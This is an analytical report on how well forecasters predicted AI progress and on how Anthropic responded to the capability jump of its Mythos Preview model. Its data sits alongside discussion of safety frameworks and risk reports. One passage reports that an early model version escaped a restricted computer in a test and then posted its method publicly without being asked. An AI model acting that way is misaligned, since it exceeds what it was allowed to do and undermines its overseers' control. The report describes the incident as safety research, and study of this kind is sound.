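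The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about thirty times the actual amount. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur.

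In 2025 the institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The most recent scoring is by a panel member, Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32 per cent at the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. The best score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He also forecast 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026, and the record passed 50 per cent a year early. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent on the hard problems by 2030.

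The panel did no better on mathematical research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60 per cent chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. If the chance is the same every year, 60 per cent over 15 years works out to about 6 per cent a year. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the problems in September 2026, ten months after the paper came out. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for a result of that kind was about 2054.

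The panellists have since revised upwards, though perhaps not by enough. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 they forecast the longest task that a model would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also compares how important the same people, asked twice nine months apart, thought AI would be by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the average expert's answer rose by 0.20 levels and the average superforecaster's by 0.39, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

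### Two forecasters revise in early 2026

Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at the nonprofit Redwood Research, expected faster progress than most of the panel. Both decided in early 2026 that their forecasts had been too cautious, and published their reasons.

In mid-January Cotra predicted in Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50 per cent time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, and she went higher because progress seemed to have sped up recently.

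METR then estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In early March, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative and raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. Her January median had implied a doubling roughly every five months. At that rate, the time horizon would grow from 12 hours to 48 in the remaining ten months. Passing 100 hours would require a doubling about every three months, so Cotra had raised her estimate of the growth rate as well as the starting point.

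The 12-hour figure alone could hardly justify this, because its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end was barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra gave more weight to the tasks. METR's test had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), projects that would take people weeks or months.

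Cotra also theorized that longer tasks might soon stop being much harder. Several people can usefully split up a month-long project but not an hour of debugging, and most projects lasting years are collections of shorter ones. If AI agents can reliably do two weeks of work and keep good records, they may be able to handle projects of almost any size. Their time horizon would then grow faster than exponentially. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing up a large project is itself difficult.

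She did not raise every forecast. In January she had estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost completely automated by the end of the year. Other forecasters had told her this seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought it was about right.

In August, Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten of her predictions about specific tasks. She had given five of them about an 80 per cent chance of happening by the end of the year and the other five about 20 per cent. From the likelier group, AI systems had by then finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad and probably made a passable visual novel. From the less likely group, they had arguably done research worthy of a top mathematics journal, but they were nowhere near organising a wedding. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted.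 However, her probabilities implied four successes in the first group and one in the second by the end of the year, and the results with four and a half months left were close to that, at about three and one. She may have been wrong about the pace but given fairly good odds for the year as a whole.

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were both significantly better than he had expected. He thought this "isn't that much of an update by itself", since some models will be fairly large jumps. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, even though he had taken the earlier models into account, and he thought Codex 5.3 and 5.4 probably had too. He raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under 30. He had also expected progress to be slower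 in 2026 than in 2025, and now expected it to be faster.

A forecaster can reasonably react more to a second surprise than to the first, even if both are equally strong evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that progress has moved to a faster trend, and that a model as good as Opus 4.5 is four times as likely if it has. One such model raises the probability to 17 per cent, and a second raises it to 46 per cent. The second surprise moves the estimate more than twice as much because the first has already made the faster trend a serious possibility. The calculation assumes that the results are independent, which is probably not true of models released a few months apart by one company.

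Besides the releases, Greenblatt had evidence from trying the models on software projects whose results were easy to check. The models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work. He estimated that their time horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's test, whereas he had expected it to be about 4 times as long. On this kind of work, a model can write its own tests and keep correcting mistakes until the code passes.

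He also gave evidence against a shorter timeline. Models still had poor judgement about what to try and when a result was good, and their judgement was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. He suspected that judgement depends largely on pretraining, which he thought was advancing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. On a research task that required good ideas, the models made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. He had seen them make many foolish mistakes while automating research. He also thought their failures on METR's test came mostly from real limits that better elicitation would not remove. He added that his estimates were unstable and had moved back towards longer timelines in the week before he published.

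### Forecasts that proved too fast

The best-known aggressive forecast of the period is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that by the end of 2025 overall progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's market value and the help AI gave to AI research were also below the scenario's predictions.

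Other predictions held up. OpenAI's annualised revenue, one month's revenue times twelve, reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. METR's 80 per cent time horizon kept pace with the authors' intended forecast, though it fell well behind a curve they had drawn by mistake and published. The overall figure also depends on how they weighted the predictions. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but nearly half of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average over categories.

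The shortfall has shrunk since then. Their preliminary update in July 2026 put the pace at about 75 per cent, and Todd's review in October put it at 70 to 90 per cent. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought single most likely, but their median dates were later, so a pace below 100 per cent does not necessarily mean that their overall expectations were too fast.

Company leaders have made some of the most overoptimistic predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September and counted four as misses, all of which expected progress too soon. They included Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Todd thinks the leaders were only a little too fast, and that anyone who read their "six months"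 as six to eighteen months would have done well. However, the ledger covers the most publicised predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most.

A survey that fixed its questions in advance provides a fairer sample. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast AI's progress over the coming year. Most had some background in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

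| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; expert reference solution = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
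| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right for two benchmarks, too high for one and too low for two. o3's large jump on FrontierMath came soon after the survey opened, so people who answered later could take it into account. On this benchmark at least, a large surprise did not lead to another a year later. But the institute's panelists made their own forecasts for 2026 several months afterwards, and most of those were far too low.

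Cotra, who came third in this survey, overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast about a week before the o3 announcement. She also greatly underestimated revenue. Her error on software tasks in early 2026 was an underestimate, the opposite of most of her benchmark errors the year before.

Many other people also reversed their views. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that experts' timelines lengthened during 2025, and that opinion reversed as he was finishing a video explaining why. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he described them as a powerful alien tool. The ECI had risen at a roughly constant rate since September 2024. Some of these people had probably over-reacted to disappointing products in 2025, so part of their later surprise came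 from having expected less than the trend implied.

### What happened after each revision

Most of these misses don't show whether people adjust their forecasts enough after being wrong, because the forecasters had no chance to revise between them. Judging that requires cases in which someone saw a result and then made another forecast.

| Forecaster | Earlier error | After revising |
|---|---|---|
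| Hypermind crowd, MATH | Far too low for 2022 | Within range for 2023 |
| Hypermind crowd, MMLU | Too low for 2022 | Too low again, by more |
| Steinhardt, MATH and MMLU | Expected slower progress than the crowd in 2021 | Well calibrated for 2023 |
| Tournament superforecasters, MATH | Far too low in the first stage | Higher, but still too low |
| Cotra | Too high on most 2025 benchmarks | Too low on software tasks in 2026 |
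| Greenblatt | Too low in late 2025 | Too low again in early 2026 |
| Todd | Too low in early and mid-2025 | More accurate, by his own account |

The second error was in the same direction as the first in three of the seven cases. The sample is small and uneven, and the MATH and MMLU rows depend largely on the same few models. Still, the sample is enough to reject a simple rule that one upward surprise leads to another.

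The pattern is clearer when forecasters are grouped by what they initially expected. Superforecasters guessed too low on language-model benchmarks in 2021 and 2022 and again on the panel in 2025, while people who already expected rapid progress erred in both directions. This looks more like a lasting difference in starting assumptions than one surprise causing another. It fits the earlier slope calculation, in which a forecaster who starts far from the truth can follow the right formula and still guess too low for years. Hypermind's second MMLU forecast is harder to excuse, because it was below the score that published techniques could already reach.

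Forecasters whose errors shrank had usually worked out the cause of those errors. Steinhardt listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and estimated how many points each would add. Todd found that his forecasts in early 2025 were often halfway between the faster trend that began in 2024 and the older one, because he had been unsure which would hold. That was a sensible hedge, but it makes forecasts too low for as long as the faster trend lasts. By the end of 2025 he was basing his forecasts on the faster trend, and he says these later forecasts were more accurate, though they have had less than a year to be tested.

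### How selection affects the record

Forecasters who have just been surprised are more likely to write about it than those whose forecasts came true. Cotra and Greenblatt each published because their expectations had changed, so their two accounts of repeated underestimation in the same month are weaker evidence than they seem. Cotra's review of 2025 is a useful check because she scored every answer she had given to a survey written by others. Her benchmark forecasts had mostly been too high.

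The direction of the errors also depends on which questions forecasters are asked. The machine learning experts in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which Cotra and Piper also discuss, erred in both directions. Progress was faster than they expected in language and programming, but slower in games and robotics. Later contests asked mostly about language models, where forecasts had been too low. Cotra warns that her 2026 tasks may be unusually easy for AI because she chose ones that were easy to specify. Forecasters also do worse outside technology. Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

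The design of benchmarks also biases forecasts. Researchers design new benchmarks that current models fail, so forecasters usually start from a low score. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability rises. Equal gains in ability could take successive models from 2 per cent to 13, 53, 89 and 98. A forecaster who expects each rise to match the last would predict 24 per cent for the third model, which is 29 points too low, and 92 or 93 for the fourth, which is slightly too high. Steady progress can therefore put scores far above forecasts on a new benchmark and slightly below them later. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified roughly fit this pattern. Todd says he had overlooked this effect, which means that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent can reflect as large a gain in ability as one from 10 to 20.

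Selection can't explain all of the misses, because Steinhardt and the Forecasting Research Institute chose their questions before anyone knew the answers, and forecasters were still too low on most of the AI questions. Forecasters also underestimated revenue in 2025, though revenue has no ceiling and no S-shaped curve. The panel's superforecasters underestimated it again when they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July.

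### Outsiders and developers

People inside a company may already know a result that surprises outsiders. In a comment on Steinhardt's 2023 results, one participant in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament said he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score many months before the public. The Hypermind crowd's largest error of that round was therefore about a result that some people had already seen. Developers can see loss curves, intermediate checkpoints and unreleased models, so their errors should be smaller over short periods and have different causes.

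Outsiders also tend to forecast the best score from any company, while a developer forecasts its own next model. If five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of exceeding the top of their own forecast range, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent. An outsider who bases a range for the industry's best score on one typical developer will therefore be surprised far more often than that developer.

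A developer can still make some of the same mistakes. Mythos Preview landed above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models even though Anthropic had internal data. A developer that saw a few months of faster progress in early 2025 would have faced Todd's choice between the old trend and the new one, with better data but hardly any more releases to judge by.

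## The Claude models before and after Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced that choice in April 2026. Its best models' capability scores had stayed close to a straight line since Claude 3 Opus in early 2024, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line. Anthropic has since measured at least five more models on the same scale, so the Claude models are the most direct public evidence of what follows a capability surprise.

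### A bend in the trend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, introduced the *AECI*, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the company's internal tests added. The first version used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and tests connect the two sets of data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic had published no forecast on this scale, so this report has to use the old trend line instead.

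To look for acceleration, Anthropic kept only the models that set a new record. It fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen release, the *breakpoint*, and another to the scores after it. The *slope ratio* is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The lowest ratio came from the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and the highest from the one at Opus 4.6, where it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

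A range this wide is what a single jump would produce. Suppose a new model lands J points above a line that rises by g points a year, and the breakpoint lies t years back. If the underlying rate has not changed at all, the slope from the breakpoint to the new model is still g + J/t, so

slope ratio = 1 + J / (g × t)

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line rising by 13.6 points a year. Those figures give a slope ratio of 3.6 if the breakpoint is set two months earlier, and 2.1 if it is set four and a half months earlier. A slope ratio calculated on the day of a surprise therefore cannot distinguish a level jump from a slope change. Results from later models can be used to tell them apart, because the ratio shrinks towards 1 as t, the time since the breakpoint, grows after a level jump, but not after a slope change.

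Anthropic reported that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few helped determine the model's score and the error range was wide. It considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker. The ratio stayed relatively stable when Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, but it acknowledged in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method.

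Anthropic also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every model looks like a break when it is new. This could have been its most informative check, but the card does not give the result. A ratio of 1.86 would mean little if Opus 4.5 had produced a similar one on its own release day. Outsiders could not easily repeat the check because Anthropic published the scores only as a chart. For *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the statistical consultant abstatisticalconsulting had to read the values off that chart.

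Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upward in the period leading up to Mythos Preview. It said it did not know whether the upward bend would continue with future models.

### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

The cause of the bend mattered because Anthropic's safety framework has a capability threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly enough to compress two years of progress into one. The bend could mean that a model had crossed this threshold only if AI assistance, rather than people, had caused it. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the company's pace of progress.

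Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances, who said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that this was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were commercially sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more detail.

It also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before that model existed, so any AI contribution came from its weaker predecessors. This is correct, but it also means that the April scores could not show how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on the next models.

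The third reason came from an informal staff poll with 130 responses. Staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, since research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. Doubling the rate would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

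That calculation depends heavily on how progress responds to researchers' output. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to output raised to the power ε. If doubling the rate takes a 40-fold gain in output, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed it up by a factor of about 1.75, which implies an ε of 0.4. A 5.6-fold gain would then double the rate. Anthropic and Greenblatt could therefore accept the same poll results and still disagree about whether the threshold was close.

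Anthropic staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had delivered a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. Anthropic noted that it followed up only on positive claims, which could bias the result.

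Anthropic based its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold mainly on daily experience rather than on any of this. In daily use, Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

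### The releases that followed

If the surprise was part of a cluster, the next models should have beaten forecasts that took Mythos Preview into account. Anthropic could have expected those models to return to the old line, follow a parallel line 5.8 points higher, or follow a steeper one.

| Model | AECI score (95% range) | Position relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 (156.2–162.8) | 5.8 points above |
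| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | 1.0 point above |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | On trend |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | Above, like the Mythos models |
| Model 2 (unreleased) | About 163 | Above |

Small differences in the table mean little, because Anthropic refits the index whenever it adds a model. The scores for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also come from a smaller set of 11 evaluations, on which Mythos Preview scored 158.3.

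Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and the new model returned to the earlier trend. In its card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year, while Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above it, or less than one month. On the public index, Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives the model a score of 157, compared with 156 for Opus 4.6 in February.

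Opus 4.7 came too early to show whether Mythos Preview would speed up later work. Its development was probably well advanced by 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview widely.

Mythos 5 was a better test. Anthropic tested it in June and also released it to the public, with more safeguards, as Fable 5. Anthropic argued that if Mythos Preview had begun a compounding acceleration, Mythos 5 should have risen further above the old trend line. Instead it was on the same trend line, "simply shifted up by the Mythos Preview capability jump". It scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview, about two months of progress at the old rate. At the steepest slope in the April card, 67.4 points a year, two months would have added 11 points.

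These scores are good evidence against the steepest slope, but not against a doubling of the old rate. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. At double the old rate, the score would have risen 4.5 points in two months instead of 2.3, and that 2.2-point difference is too small to detect with so much noise. The noise may be lower, because the models took many of the same tests and their scores probably share some of the error.

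METR also tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved. METR considered the results consistent with progress roughly on trend, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

Opus 5 had the highest score Anthropic had published, though its score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's. Opus 5 was also the first Opus model to score above the old trend line. Anthropic did not interpret this as a further change in slope, but said the evidence was not conclusive.

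Anthropic's August risk report described an internal model called Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator thezvi, puts it only about 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for Mythos Preview. thezvi suspects that Model 2 was built for internal research. If so, a general index like AECI would understate its effect on the speed of future progress.

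Anthropic's latest public model is Fable 5.2. The same commentator reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that it scored 79 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which the best models scored under 1 per cent in March. Scores on one new benchmark can rise this quickly even when overall progress is steady, so the result does not show whether the model is above the trend.

A developer that raised its line by 5.8 points after Mythos Preview would have forecast the Mythos models well but overestimated Opus 4.7 and 4.8. One that kept the old line would have been right about those two and underestimated the rest. Neither would have seen results exceed its forecasts by a growing margin, as the steeper line predicted they would.

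A faulty test shows why even this reading is uncertain. One of Anthropic's evaluations asks each model to make a small language model train faster. Anthropic had been running it on whichever type of processor was available, which distorted the results, so in June it repeated the test on a fixed type. Opus 4.6's speed-up barely changed, going from 30.1-fold to 30.8-fold, but Mythos Preview's rose from 42.4 to 60.8 and Opus 4.7's from 34.8 to 50.7. The original test had missed more than half of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 and most of the gain made by Opus 4.7, the model that had supposedly returned to trend.

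### Whether the models belong on one line

Anthropic refers to Opus-class and Mythos-class models, and material leaked before the April announcement described a new tier larger than Opus. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi attributes Mythos Preview's departure from the trend to its larger size. If so, the Opus and Mythos models may follow two parallel trend lines, and Mythos Preview would be the first point on the higher line rather than an outlier from the old one.

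Anthropic's method of calculating the slope ratio makes this problem worse because it counts only models that set a record. The series runs through Opus models until February, switches to a Mythos model in April, and leaves out Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Switching to a larger tier would produce a bend even if both tiers were improving at the old rate. Anthropic could largely have foreseen such a bend, since it had decided to train the larger model.

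Opus 5 is evidence that size alone does not explain the gain. If only larger models could reach the higher line, Opus 5 should have stayed near Opus 4.8, but it matched Mythos 5. The methods behind Mythos Preview may also have worked in smaller models a few months later, or Anthropic may have used its larger models to help train Opus 5.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in his December paper on measuring capabilities that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates have typically been too high. This weakens the idea that the year's gains came mainly from enormous training runs. But Kaplan did not identify those frontier models, so his figures don't rule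 out an unusually large run for Mythos Preview. He also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to discover better algorithms.

Gains from better algorithms carry over to later models more readily than gains from a larger tier do, and the release of Opus 5 fits that pattern.

This spread is clearer in hacking ability than in the general index. ExploitBench tests models on writing attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Models can earn up to 16 points for the steps towards a complete attack.

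| Model | Average ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 9.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Mythos 5 | 10.8 |
| Opus 5 | 10.1 |

In Anthropic's later round of tests, Opus 4.8 produced two complete attacks and Opus 5 produced 99, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity. This increase would have badly surprised a forecaster who looked only at earlier Opus models, but not one who treated Mythos Preview as a guide to what Opus models could soon do.

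Epoch AI's index of hacking ability put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The surprise at Anthropic was therefore some guide to OpenAI's model, but a forecaster who expected GPT-5.5 to be as far ahead of the trend as Mythos Preview would have overestimated it.

### Whether April was an early sign

The strongest evidence for a lasting acceleration came in November, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for released and unreleased models, along with computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

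EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 1.9-fold acceleration in AECI scores as the central figure. The same index had shown a parallel line in the summer. The results differ partly because METR's period includes the April jump. A single jump of 5.8 points on top of the old rate of 13.6 points a year would produce a full year's gain of 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. A ratio of 1.9 requires about 26 points, so the jump accounts for a little under half of the acceleration.

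The published scores up to July do not show acceleration beyond the April jump. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, which puts the line at about 153 in early April. The line would have reached about 157 by 15 July, the latest date that the August risk report covers. Model 2 scored about 163, roughly 6 points above the line, so the gap had barely changed. If the rate of improvement had doubled, the gap would have grown by nearly 4 points. This calculation is rough, because the scores come from different versions of the index and Model 2 may be stronger than its score suggests. Still, it implies that the case for further acceleration rests mainly on later models or on evidence that isn't public.

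Much of that evidence is likely to remain private. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and its estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. The lower figures are compatible with a single jump and no lasting change in the rate.

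Evidence from other sources also points to faster progress. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assess public models on skills relevant to AI research and conclude that these skills are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The growing difficulty of measurement is a reason to widen forecast ranges even if the rate of progress is known.

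METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. That timing fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. The model was in internal use by February, so much of the work on it probably took place in late 2025, when people were still responsible for more of the acceleration.

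The April jump and the autumn acceleration therefore probably had different main causes. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily from February, though, so the model may have caused some of the later acceleration. In that case, the April jump would be better described as one cause of the acceleration than as the first sign that it was already under way. Nobody outside Anthropic can test this directly, because that would require knowing which later advances depended on which models.

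METR's figures also suggest that Anthropic's April calculation was too cautious. If AI assistance accounts for 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it speeds up progress about 1.7-fold. That would require a 17-fold gain in researchers' productivity with the ε of 0.19 implied by Anthropic's calculation, or a 3.7-fold gain with the 0.4 implied by Greenblatt's. The latter is close to what staff reported in April. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. But code is only one part of research, so this figure doesn't settle which value of ε is right.

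The most plausible reading is that the surprise was followed by faster progress several months later, but did not predict the next few results. A developer that doubled its expected rate of progress in April would have overestimated the next two Opus models, while one that treated the jump as a one-off would have been poorly prepared for the faster progress in the autumn.

### How Anthropic responded

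Anthropic began to respond before it published any scores. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use.

The review did not catch everything, and Anthropic later said that it had not understood the risk from early versions when it first deployed them internally. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape a restricted computer and get a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic had struggled to reproduce in its automated tests the long working sessions in which such behaviour occurred. The capability surprise exposed a weakness in the safety tests as well as in the forecast.

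In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who were to use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said its safety framework did not require this restriction. The framework did require a public discussion of how a significantly more capable model changed the company's risk assessment. Anthropic chose to use the AECI for part of that discussion and to report lower confidence. Reporting lower confidence did not in itself tighten any safeguard.

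Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published with the system card, shows a developer trusting its experience less after a surprise. Anthropic had argued that a new model was unlikely to have dangerous goals because similar earlier models had shown no sign of them. It gave that argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the differences between that model and Opus 4.6 were larger than those between previous releases. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

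Section 10, the last part of the update, discusses observations that could change the assessment and how far it applies to future models. Three days after publication, Anthropic revised its statements about future risks in that section and the introduction to clarify that they covered only failures like those it had found in Mythos Preview, not every risk from misaligned models. Anthropic believed it had an achievable path to reducing the failures it knew about, but that gives little reassurance about a future model that surprises the company in a new way.

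In its August risk report, a regular requirement of the framework, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and it did not present keeping Model 2 internal as a safety response.

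The public version of the report stated that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

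The distinction matters because the threshold was two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The framework allows this because the threshold applies to expected as well as observed acceleration. Anthropic had said in April that it did not know whether the bend would continue, and with no fixed rule for how much evidence it needed to change its answer, it had to use its judgement.

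The measures that slowed Anthropic most came at the end of the month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

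These measures appear to have been discretionary. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and it came nearly eight months after Mythos Preview. Of these measures, the 14-day wait most directly addresses the possible link between one model and the next, because it gives Anthropic time to study a model before that model helps build its successor. The delay may have a much smaller effect on the overall pace. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

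## What safety frameworks require after a missed forecast

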